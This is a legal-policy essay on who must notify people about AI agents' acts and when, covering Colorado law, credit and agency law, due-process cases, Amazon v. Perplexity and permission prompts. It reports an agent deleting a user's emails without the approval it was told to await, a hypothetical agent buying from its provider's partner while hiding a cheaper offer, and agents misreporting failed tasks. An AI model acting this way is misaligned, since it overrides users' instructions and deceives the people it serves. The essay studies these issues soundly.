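Colorado divides the duties between developers and deployers by statute. Its original 2024 act required developers to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's purpose and known limitations, and guidance on how to use and monitor it. The deployer then had to notify the people affected. Under SB 26-189, developers still inform deployers, and deployers still inform consumers. The bill drops the 2024 act's risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

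The division suits a scoring model better than an agent. A developer can describe in advance what a credit model takes into account, and that description will hold for every applicant. But Ana's bank cannot learn from documentation written in advance that its agent misread her March account statement. The bank needs the action log from her case, which may be on the developer's servers. A statute that requires the developer to provide documentation, but not logs, leaves the deployer with a duty it may be unable to perform.

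Some states have also required or proposed that deployers identify the product they use or its supplier. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants the trade name of their hiring technology, according to Epstein Becker Green. Illinois proposed in May 2026 that employers identify both the product and its developer, but withdrew the proposal in June. Similarly, a credit refusal letter names the credit bureau, which is useful because the bureau must then show the applicant its file on her. An applicant who knows the name of a hiring product can look it up, but she has nowhere to send a dispute unless another law requires the vendor to respond.

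### The chain behind an agent

Chloe's case involves more parties. A model developer trained the language model. An application builder added tools and instructions and sold the result as an agent for handling parcels. The delivery company is both the deployer and the user, and another firm operates the shared database. Other companies' agents may act on the merged entry. For example, a shop's agent might find a stranger's unpaid bills under Chloe's name and refuse her a store card.

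Credit law would give Chloe a notice only at this last step. The shop would owe her a letter. If the database operator regularly supplies payment histories for such decisions, it might count as a reporting agency, which the letter would have to name. The FCRA's definition of such agencies extends to nonprofit cooperatives. She could then dispute the entry, perhaps a year after the merge. To reach her earlier, a law would have to place the duty on someone further up the chain. That could be the party that has a relationship with the affected person, the party that knows what happened, or the party that can undo it.

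| Affected person | Has the relationship | Has the knowledge | Can undo the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, refused a loan | The bank | The bank, or the application builder if it holds the log | The bank |
| Ben, whose agent cancelled a subscription | The company that provides his agent | The same company | The subscription seller |
| Ben's landlord, who got an email | Ben | The company that provides Ben's agent | Nobody, though Ben can send a correction |
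| Chloe, whose records the agent merged | Nobody | The delivery company and the database operator, each in part | The database operator |

In Ana's case, all three rules require the bank to give the notice, at least if it keeps its own logs, which helps explain why credit law has had so little trouble deciding who must give it. The relationship rule is also practical, because the sender has an address and the recipient recognises the sender's name. But under that rule the landlord could get notice only from Ben, who may not have read the email his agent sent, and Chloe would get no notice from anyone.

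A rule based on knowledge covers Chloe, but it gives companies a reason not to keep logs, since a company that doesn't know about her has no duty to notify her. Lawmakers could require logs, but they would still have to decide how far up the chain that duty extends. The model developer may have processed every word of the agent's work, but it would have to read its customers' traffic to notify people like Chloe. Most customers would object, and Chloe might too, because that traffic includes her payment history.

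The ability to undo the act matters most to the person affected, since the database operator could send the notice together with the repair. But a duty based on that ability would apply erratically. Nobody can unsend an email, so the rule would require no notice of some irreversible acts, which are often the worst. It can also burden a company that did nothing wrong.

A better arrangement would split the task, as credit law does between lender and bureau. If one of the parties has a relationship with the recipient, that party would send the notice. Otherwise the duty would fall on the deployer whose login the agent used, because that company decided to give the agent access and can be identified from the database's records. The application builder would have to supply the log, and the database operator would have to supply the contact details and the correction. A version of the CFPB's commentary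 on outsourced letters could protect a company that passed on accurate information in time. The arrangement is weakest for personal agents. Ben gave his agent access to his email, so the duty would fall on him, but a rule that made him write to everyone his agent contacts would be widely ignored. The company that provides the agent is a more realistic choice in that case, perhaps by adding a line to each message.

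### Reaching the recipient

A lender rarely has to look for the recipient, because applicants supply their addresses. When two people apply together, Regulation B lets the lender notify only the primary applicant, if it is clear who that is. The rule does not require the lender to notify a guarantor, even if the guarantor's own credit history caused the refusal.

The best-developed standards for notifying people who are harder to find come from constitutional law. They bind governments and courts, not delivery companies, but they address the same problem. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue over how the bank had managed the money. The bank announced the proceeding only in a newspaper, as state law allowed, and the announcement did not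 name the beneficiaries.

The Supreme Court held that newspaper notice was not enough for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank had. Justice Jackson wrote that "a mere gesture" does not satisfy due process, and that the sender must use means that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might reasonably adopt. The bank therefore had to mail notice to those beneficiaries. Newspaper notice was enough for people the bank could not find with due diligence, and for those with remote or uncertain interests whom it could have traced only by further investigation. Jackson did not require that investigation because its cost would have come out of the trusts, and because the beneficiaries had a common interest, so objections from those who received letters would protect the rest.

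The second reason doesn't apply to Chloe, because nobody else will object to her record except possibly the stranger who now shares it. If the agent had instead applied one wrong rule to 50,000 entries, a complaint from any one of the people affected could expose the error for everyone, and the company could more easily defend using a public announcement to notify those it couldn't trace. Cost also matters less than it did in 1950, because software can search a customer database for almost nothing.

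*Jones v. Flowers* (2006) deals with a notice that the sender knows was not delivered. Gary Jones had moved out of his house in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the property taxes went unpaid after he paid off his mortgage. The state sent a certified letter to the house to warn him that it would sell the property. Nobody signed for the letter, and the post office returned it marked "unclaimed". Two years later the state advertised the sale in a newspaper and sent another certified letter, which also came back. It then sold the house for about $21,000, roughly a quarter of its value.

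The Court held, by five votes to three, that when a letter comes back the state must take further reasonable steps if any are practicable. The state could have used ordinary mail, which needs no signature, or posted a notice on the door. It did not have to search the telephone book for Jones's new address. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the state's method should be judged by what it knew when it sent the letter, not by what happened afterward. The majority's approach suits automated notices, since a mail server usually reports a bad address within minutes.

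A reasonable attempt by the delivery company to notify Chloe would start with the address in her entry before the merge. The merged entry may show the stranger's address, and a letter sent there would tell the wrong household about her payments. Chloe has also never heard of the company, so a message from it about a mix-up in her records would look a lot like fraud. The shop that first put her in the database could send the notice on the company's behalf, much as one letter can cover several lenders. A post on the company's website would be inadequate while anyone still holds her address, but defensible if the agent deleted the entries outright and no backup survives.

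## What an agent owes the person it acts for and the people it deals with

Ana's bank is on the other side of the transaction and has no duty to get her a good loan. Ben's agent works for Ben, so he can expect the kind of report that a lawyer, an estate agent or a good assistant would give him.

The duties of people who act for others come from agency law, which is part of the common law. The person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. Agency law covers what the agent must tell the principal and the legal position of outsiders. In Ben's week, the outsiders include his landlord, the printer shop and the subscription company.

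### What a human agent must report

American courts often take these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of case law. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The principal can ask to hear less, and the agent may withhold facts if sharing them would violate a superior duty to someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) adds that agents must disclose their own breaches and be able to show that they disclosed enough.

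Unlike Regulation B, section 8.11 has no list of acts and no sample form, because the duty depends on what a particular principal cares about. An assistant who knows that her employer boycotts a brand must say so if she buys it, though another employer wouldn't want to hear about it.

Conflicts of interest fall under stricter rules. An agent owes the principal loyalty, which rules out making secret profits, helping the other side of the deal, competing with the principal, and using the principal's confidential information for other ends. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill $10,000 and keep the difference. A principal can consent to a conflict only after the agent discloses the material facts. Without that disclosure, the agent is in breach even if the principal lost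 nothing, so nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise, whereas an insurer must do so under *Safeco*.

### Why Ben's agent is not an agent in law

These duties bind people and organisations, not software. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explain that the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. They also doubt that courts would treat the company behind the software as Ben's agent, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, and Ben doesn't control the company. They concede that a company offering to transact for people acts much like a traditional agent. A court could plausibly compare it to a travel agency, but Ben can't be sure that it would.

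According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Christina Lee calls the developers who design and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but hidden influence over what the agents do. She argues that agency law has no category for these developers, so courts lack a clear basis for imposing duties on them that would protect users and outsiders. She proposes reworking existing duties, including loyalty, to account for this influence.

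The influence often comes through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to the user's input. Riedl and Desai point to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. They imagine a user who asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget but never learns of the cheaper offer.

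Lee's term fits this case well. But a provider also gives its agents many instructions that protect the user, such as an instruction to ask before spending large sums. Ben would learn little from a list of all of them. A disclosure duty should single out instructions that serve someone else's commercial interest.

### Whether the old duties would work

Kolt accepts that agency law identifies the right problems but doubts that its usual remedies will work on software. A human agent who hides a kickback risks losing money, a licence or a reputation. An AI agent doesn't by default value any of these, and Kolt warns that making it care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also result from incompetence, which incentives can't fix. For example, an agent that botches a cancellation may not detect that it failed.

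Section 8.11 is also hard to apply because it depends on what the agent knows or should know, and Kolt notes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent knows. Monitoring the agent instead would be difficult, since agents can work too fast for Ben to follow, and he delegated these chores so that he wouldn't have to watch them. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it could make the same errors.

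These objections are much weaker against a duty placed on the provider than against one placed on the software, because companies respond to fines and a regulator could define what a provider "should know" as whatever its action log shows. If the subscription company's website returned an error, the log contains that error whether or not the model responded to it. (Whether to believe the agent's own account is a separate problem.) The objection about attention still applies, because a report is no use to Ben if he doesn't read it. A log is also weak evidence about shops the agent never visited.

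Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that disclosure isn't enough. It helps only consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go, and the user of an agent may never see the options it passed over. They want legislation or regulation that puts a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, with at least four obligations:

- disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent;
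- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
- use the data collected during a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would apply only when an agent acts within the authority a user has delegated to it. The proposal follows the federal pensions statute of 1974, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The duty would apply first in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

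The case for loyalty is strongest against hidden steering. A ban on harmful steering would protect the buyer in Riedl and Desai's example even if he read nothing, while a general statement that the provider "may earn a commission" would not tell him he had overpaid by $25. But someone has to decide when steering "materially" undermines a user's interests, which again requires a baseline. The proposal's early targets also leave out Ben's printer. Loyalty does little about honest mistakes, either. Under the brief's proposal, companies would report serious mistakes, including major departures from instructions, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but Ben himself needs to hear about a failed cancellation before the next payment.

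Kolt also mentions a presumption of disloyalty, which the agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user. Like Colorado's presumption about hiring software, it would put the burden of producing evidence on the side that has the records. Applying it to every purchase would be excessive, but it would be reasonable when an agent buys from its provider's commercial partner despite a cheaper offer in its log.

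### What Ben should hear about

If the provider owed Ben the duty in section 8.11, it would have to tell him about at least four kinds of event. The right-hand column shows how little current US law requires it to tell him.

| Event to report | Example | Legal basis now |
|---|---|---|
| A departure from his instructions | He set a limit of $150 for the printer and the agent paid $180 | His contract with the provider, or the ban on deceptive practices if the provider advertised that its agent keeps to limits |
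| A failed or partial task | The subscription company accepts cancellations only by phone, and the agent gave up | The same |
| A commitment made in his name | The agent promised the landlord that Ben would be at home on Thursday | No specific duty on the provider, though sellers and card companies send records of purchases |
| An option dropped because of someone else's commercial interest | The agent skipped a cheaper shop that pays its provider no commission | The FTC's endorsement guides and its ban on unfair or deceptive practices, both largely untested on agents |

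Departures from instructions can be serious. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox instead. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program. When people run such software on their own computers, there may be no company that could owe them a report, so the software itself would have to provide one.

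A commitment is the easiest of these events to miss. Sellers usually confirm orders by email, but Ben's agent manages his inbox and might file the confirmation before he sees it. Promises like the one about Thursday produce no receipt. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, warns that European disclosure rules rest on the assumption that a person evaluates the information. That assumption fails when an agent does the buying. The provider should therefore report commitments itself rather than rely on the other party to do so.

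A duty to disclose the options an agent dropped has the best claim to a legal basis of its own. The FTC's guides call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement, and a shopping agent's choice looks much like an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory apply to agents, but they don't know whether regulators will enforce them that way. The FTC AI cases they cite, such as the one against the "AI lawyer" DoNotPay, concerned exaggerated marketing. In the EU, traders that let consumers search for products must disclose paid placement in the results, and a regulator could try to extend that rule to an agent that returns a single result.

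The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would strengthen several of the duties in the table. It would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and forbid them to benefit their provider to the user's detriment. The HAI brief still described it as a discussion draft in August.

Delegation complicates these duties. Ben's agent might hand the cancellation to another company's agent, and Kolt asks whether such a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top of the chain. Reporting only to the agent is simpler, but Ben would read a summary of a summary, and "the site asked for a phone call" might reach him as "cancellation in progress". The provider could have routine results go only to the appointing agent, and pass failures and commitments on to Ben unedited.

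### What the landlord may assume

Agency law's rules for outsiders concern hidden principals. Suppose that Ben sends a human assistant to order the printer. The Restatement distinguishes three cases in sections 6.01 to 6.03:

- If she says that she is buying for Ben, he is a disclosed principal. The contract is between him and the shop, and she is not a party to it.
- If she says only that she is buying for a client, Ben is an unidentified principal. She is a party to the contract as well as Ben, unless she and the shop agree otherwise.
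- If she says nothing about a client, Ben is an undisclosed principal. The shop can hold her to the contract as if she had bought for herself, and it can usually hold Ben to it too.

An assistant who wants to avoid paying for Ben's printer therefore has a good reason to tell the shop that she is buying it for him. Riedl and Desai observe that the rules encourage people to share information in this way. An agent who claims authority she lacks can also be liable to the shop for its loss.

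Software can't be sued, so the incentive disappears. The rules also address concealment of the principal, which isn't the problem here. Ben's agent writes from his email account and pays with his card, so the landlord and the shop know who the principal is but don't know that there is an agent.

When Ben's AI assistant emails his landlord about the leaking tap, the landlord will assume that Ben knows what the email says, and may rely on its promise about Thursday while Ben is making other plans. Whether Ben has read the message matters more to the landlord than whether software wrote it. One could argue that recipients have never had a right to know who drafted a message, since secretaries have long written letters for other people to sign and few recipients expected to be told, but whoever signed such a letter had usually read it. A line such as "Ben's AI assistant sent this and he has not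 reviewed it" would tell the landlord both who wrote the email and that Ben hasn't read it.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, comes closest to requiring such a line. Providers must design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule plainly covers a customer service chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that emails a third party.

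If a provider advertises that its agent will handle Ben's correspondence, it intends the agent to deal with the people who write to him. It would then have a weak argument that the agent is intended to interact with Ben and merely uses email as a tool on his behalf. A single notice about a tap might not count as an interaction, but exchanging six emails with the landlord to arrange a plumber does. If Ben reads and approves a draft before it goes out, the message is probably his own and the article doesn't apply. The exception for obvious cases won't help the provider, since nothing about an email from Ben's address suggests that a machine wrote it.

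Even on a broad reading, Article 50(1) has limited reach. It binds the provider but not Ben, so he would not breach it by telling his agent to delete the line. It protects only natural persons, so it does not cover a shop's server or any agent the landlord uses to read his email. It also does not require disclosure of who is behind the agent or what the agent has authority to promise. In the United States, California's bot law is narrower still. It applies when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive people about what it is in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it would not cover a complaint about a tap.

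### Contracts that software makes

For over 25 years, US law has provided for software that makes contracts. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review at the time. The Act bars denying a contract legal effect solely because such a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed the terms.

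Neither E-SIGN nor UETA requires anyone to disclose that a program is involved, or requires the program's provider to tell Ben what the program has agreed to. E-SIGN also doesn't settle when an agent's action is attributable to him, which is the point in dispute if he asked for one printer and the agent ordered ten. UETA's error rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it, but it doesn't protect a person whose own agent made the mistake.

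Riedl and Desai argue that commercial practice already gives sellers most of the protection they need. A bank or card company tells the shop whether the buyer can pay, for human buyers and programs alike. Agents will mostly buy through APIs, the standard connections between computer systems, which carry this information. A credit limit prevents extreme overspending, and a chargeback can often reverse a purchase the agent had no authority to make.

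This account explains payment risk well but is less convincing on authority, because a valid card shows that Ben can pay for ten printers, not that he wanted them. Chargebacks also protect users at the seller's expense, and Ben may not qualify for one, since he gave the agent his card and received the printers. Under federal credit card rules, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

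Riedl and Desai themselves identify gaps where nobody checks identity or payment, or where the check comes late. An agent told to hide whom it represents might negotiate for days before any payment. They also cite bots that book restaurant tables to resell. If no diner turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and nobody to charge. They propose that developers train agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they act for, as part of being honest. Ben's landlord faces the same gap, since no bank checks who is behind an email.

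### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some of the most popular agents log in to a shop's ordinary website as the customer instead of using an API built for agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the shop then sees only the customer, so it can't refuse a request that goes beyond what the customer authorised. Whether agents must identify themselves to websites is the main issue behind a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant.

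Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from pages behind a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself with a user-agent string, a short label that tells a website what software is visiting. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give its assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

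In March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what the customers had allowed. The injunction never took effect because the courts stayed it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

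On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its central finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person". The customers, not Perplexity, were therefore accessing Amazon's computers, through their own machines. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They ruled only on the meaning of "access" on these facts and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, such as under tort law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out.

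The ruling did not decide whether agents must identify themselves. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes two moves Amazon made in late September. Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent can't see passwords.

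Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says must operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some force, since a shop can't check an agent's authority if it doesn't know that the agent is there. But identifying the agent also lets the shop block it, and Amazon runs its own shopping agent. According to the HAI brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how that agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. A duty to identify agents would therefore need a second rule on when a shop may turn them away. Otherwise, the largest shops could use the disclosure to block agents that compare their prices with competitors' prices.

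The HAI brief suggests that agents carry a short-lived credential, which would be a better label than a user-agent string. The credential would let a bank, hospital or shop verify who the user is, which company controls the agent, and what the user has authorised it to do. If the user had authorised the agent to buy one printer, a shop could reject an order for ten.

In the meantime the user bears much of the risk. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. Amazon tells people who send Muse to its shop that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If Ben's agent logs in to a shop that forbids agents, Ben himself breaches the shop's terms and may lose his account. Section 8.11 would require a human assistant who knew of the ban to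 warn him, but no comparable rule clearly requires the provider of his AI agent to do so.

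## Whether notice comes before or after the act

Some laws require notice before a company uses software on anyone, some before a decision about one person becomes final, and others only after the decision. Ana's letter comes after the bank has refused her, but a warning that a shop forbids agents helps Ben only if it reaches him before his agent logs in.

### The deadlines in order

| When the person hears | Rule | What the rule requires |
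|---|---|---|
| Usually before any decision | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Information when a company collects data from the person, or within a month at most if the data came from elsewhere |
| Before any decision | California | A notice at or before the collection of the data |
| Before any decision | Colorado | A notice before use, which can be a public posting |
| Before a rejection | FCRA, for most jobs | A copy of the consumer report and a summary of rights |
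| Before payments stop | *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Notice with reasons, and a hearing |
| Before payments stop | *Mathews v. Eldridge* | Notice with reasons and a chance to reply in writing, with a hearing later |
| After a rejection | FCRA, for some transport jobs | Notice within three business days |
| After an adverse outcome | Colorado | An individual notice within 30 days |
| After a credit decision | Regulation B | Notice within 30 days of a completed application, or of adverse action on an existing account |

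California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), has the most demanding rule on early notice. A business must name the specific decision it will use the software for, explain how the software works, and say what happens to people who opt out. It doesn't have to repeat the notice for each use, so one notice can cover software that assigns an employee's shifts all year. Colorado's early notice only has to disclose that the software is being used and tell people how to learn more.

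A notice given before a decision can't help anyone spot a mistake in it. It is useful mainly to people who can opt out. California usually requires businesses to offer an opt-out, but a business may offer an appeal to a human instead, and many hiring tools are exempt from both requirements.

The FCRA's rule for employers comes later and concerns one person's file. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, an employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give her a copy and a written description of her rights. After rejecting her, it must also give her the ordinary notice under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* (2022). Lenders don't have to give anything before the rejection. The difference makes sense because a rejected borrower can apply for a loan again next month, but a rejected job applicant may find that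 someone else has been hired by then.

The statute sets no minimum wait between the two steps. An agent could send the report at 9:00 and the rejection at 9:01, which would arguably satisfy the wording but leave the applicant no time to dispute the report. A court might well insist on a reasonable interval, but a rule written for agents should state one. The statute also lets employers filling certain transport jobs, such as trucking, reject first and give notice within three business days if the applicant has dealt with them only by mail, telephone or computer.

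Regulation B's 30-day limit for sending notice starts at different points, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. For a new loan, it starts when the lender has all the information it normally considers, so time spent deciding counts towards the limit. For an existing account, it starts with the act itself, so a bank can close a credit card account and send the notice up to 30 days later. If an applicant doesn't accept a counteroffer, the lender has 90 days. Instead of refusing an incomplete application, the lender may warn the applicant in writing about what is missing and set a reasonable period for supplying it. An AI agent that can't open a candidate's certificate could send a similar message before rejecting the candidate.

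Colorado's 30-day period always starts with the decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a lender that already sends the federal letter doesn't have to send a separate one if the federal letter includes what Colorado requires.

### Why welfare had to continue and disability benefits could stop

When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City already warned welfare recipients before stopping their payments. A caseworker with doubts about eligibility had to discuss them with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed that payments should stop, the city sent a letter explaining why. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and send a written statement. The Court found no fault with the letter and declined to call seven days too short in general, but it objected that recipients could not appear in person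 and question witnesses until after their payments had stopped.

The Court held that a later hearing with back pay wasn't enough, because a wrongly terminated recipient would lose "the very means by which to live while he waits." State rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but the officials conceded that they didn't meet those limits. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing. The majority accepted that the government would probably never recover the money.

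Six years later the Court had to decide whether the same rule applied to disability benefits. Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and a back condition, had received them since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that he was no better. The agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to tell him it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one point about his back and said the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. In July the Social Security Administration notified him that payments would end that month. He could have asked for reconsideration and later a hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before payments stopped. Two lower courts agreed.

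Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reversed them for the Court. He weighed three factors, which American courts still use to decide what procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost in money and work.

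On the private interest, Powell reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need. A recipient might have savings or a working spouse, could turn to welfare if he became poor enough, and would get full back pay if he won. Powell admitted that the hardship could still be significant, because a final decision took more than a year after the cut-off and a disabled person could hardly take a temporary job in the meantime.

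Powell thought error was less likely in disability cases than in welfare cases because disability decisions usually depended on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing. Welfare decisions often depended on whether someone was telling the truth, and many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. Eldridge's side pointed to the rate at which officials later reversed decisions, which was 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions or 3.3 percent overall. Powell gave these figures little weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. He also expected nearly everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and thought the expense might reduce what was left for deserving claimants.

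Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, called the claim of limited hardship speculative. He noted that after the payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and their furniture was repossessed, so the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Even with full back pay, the family would still have lost the house.

In *Mathews*, Eldridge got advance notice with reasons, access to his file and a chance to reply, and Justice Powell relied on these safeguards when he approved the procedure. Lawyers often cite the case for the principle that an agency may act first and hold a hearing later. *Goldberg* required the hearing first, but both decisions support advance written notice. Neither offers much support for a benefits agency whose AI agent stops payments and informs people afterwards.

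### The test as arithmetic

Powell's factors can be turned into a rough calculation. It is an illustration and not a rule of law, and Powell himself wrote that more was at stake than weighing burdens. Prior notice is worth its cost when

p × c × L > D

where p is the chance that the act is a mistake, c is the share of mistakes that notice would catch, L is the loss that nobody can undo later, and D is the cost of the delay, including the recipient's time.

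Suppose Ben's agent is about to book him two nights in a hotel at $200 a night. On another day, it is about to delete a folder of old tax receipts to free up storage. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Act | p | c | L | p × c × L | D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with free cancellation | 10% | 80% | $5 | $0.40 | $3 | Book, then tell Ben |
| Hotel without refunds | 10% | 80% | $400 | $32 | $3 | Ask first |
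| Receipts deleted for good | 5% | 80% | $2,000 | $80 | $1 | Ask first |
| Receipts kept in a bin for 30 days | 5% | 80% | $5 | $0.20 | $1 | Delete, then tell Ben |

If cancellation is free, Ben can undo a wrong booking in a few minutes. Asking him first is worse, because it interrupts him and the price may rise while the agent waits. The agent should ask before permanently deleting a file, even though it is less likely to be wrong about the deletion than about the booking. If deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days, it no longer needs to ask. Software companies can often remove the need for a question by making the act reversible.

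Ben can undo either reversible act with little loss only if he hears about it in time. If he learns of the hotel booking after free cancellation ends, L is $400 and the agent should have asked first. The deadline for notice after an act should therefore depend on the act. A fixed 30-day deadline would be far too long for the hotel booking, and for the receipts it would fall on the day the bin empties.

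The formula has two serious weaknesses. The value of p is uncertain, as the range from 3.3 to 58.6 percent in *Mathews* suggests, and an agent's error rate can change whenever its developer updates the model. The formula also accounts only for mistakes. *Goldberg* refers to the dignity of recipients, and a person may reasonably want notice before losing a benefit even if the decision is correct.

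It also matters who bears L and who bears D. Ben bears both, so he can choose settings that suit him. When the delivery company's agent merges Chloe's records, the company avoids D and Chloe suffers L. The company has little reason to do this calculation honestly unless a law requires it to.

### What speed does to a 30-day letter

Suppose on March 1 the bank's agent closes Ana's credit card because it has confused her with another customer. Regulation B gives the bank until March 31 to notify her. Her car insurance payment fails on March 3, and the insurer's agent cancels the policy a week later. The bank could have reopened the card within minutes on March 1. By the end of the month, reopening it won't restore the insurance, and Ana may have been driving without cover for weeks.

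Slow letters caused harm before there were agents, but people handled more of the steps in between, and some of them would have telephoned Ana. Automation also removes most of the reason for the delay. A lender in 1977 needed time to type and post its letters, but an agent that can close an account in a second can send a message just as quickly. A lender might still want a few days to check the stated reasons, but it could send notice of the closure at once and the reasons later.

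Speed also makes it easier to give notice before a refusal. When an agent decides a loan in seconds, the bank can send Ana a tentative refusal the same morning with the income figure it used, and give her two days to correct it. The bank loses almost nothing by waiting, since it hasn't lent any money. This resembles the FCRA's two steps for employers and the letter Eldridge received. Advance notice works less well when delay helps the wrong person, as when an agent freezes an account that a thief is emptying.

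### Why asking every time fails

Most agents already give a kind of prior notice by showing the user a confirmation prompt and waiting for approval. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people don't read each prompt carefully, though confirmation prompts would be the safest arrangement available if they did.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show how well users catch dangerous ones. The developer site Hyrax, citing the same announcement, reports that human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 percent,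 and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic published these results to explain why it had made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, but that interest does not easily explain the decline among the human testers.

If fatigue means Ben catches only 5 percent of mistakes, a prompt about the non-refundable hotel prevents an expected loss of $2 but costs $3, so it is no longer worth sending. The prompt about permanent deletion is still worth sending because it prevents an expected loss of $5. Spotting a dangerous command is a different task from spotting a wrong date, so these numbers are only suggestive, but they imply that every needless prompt makes the next important one less effective.

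Many people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

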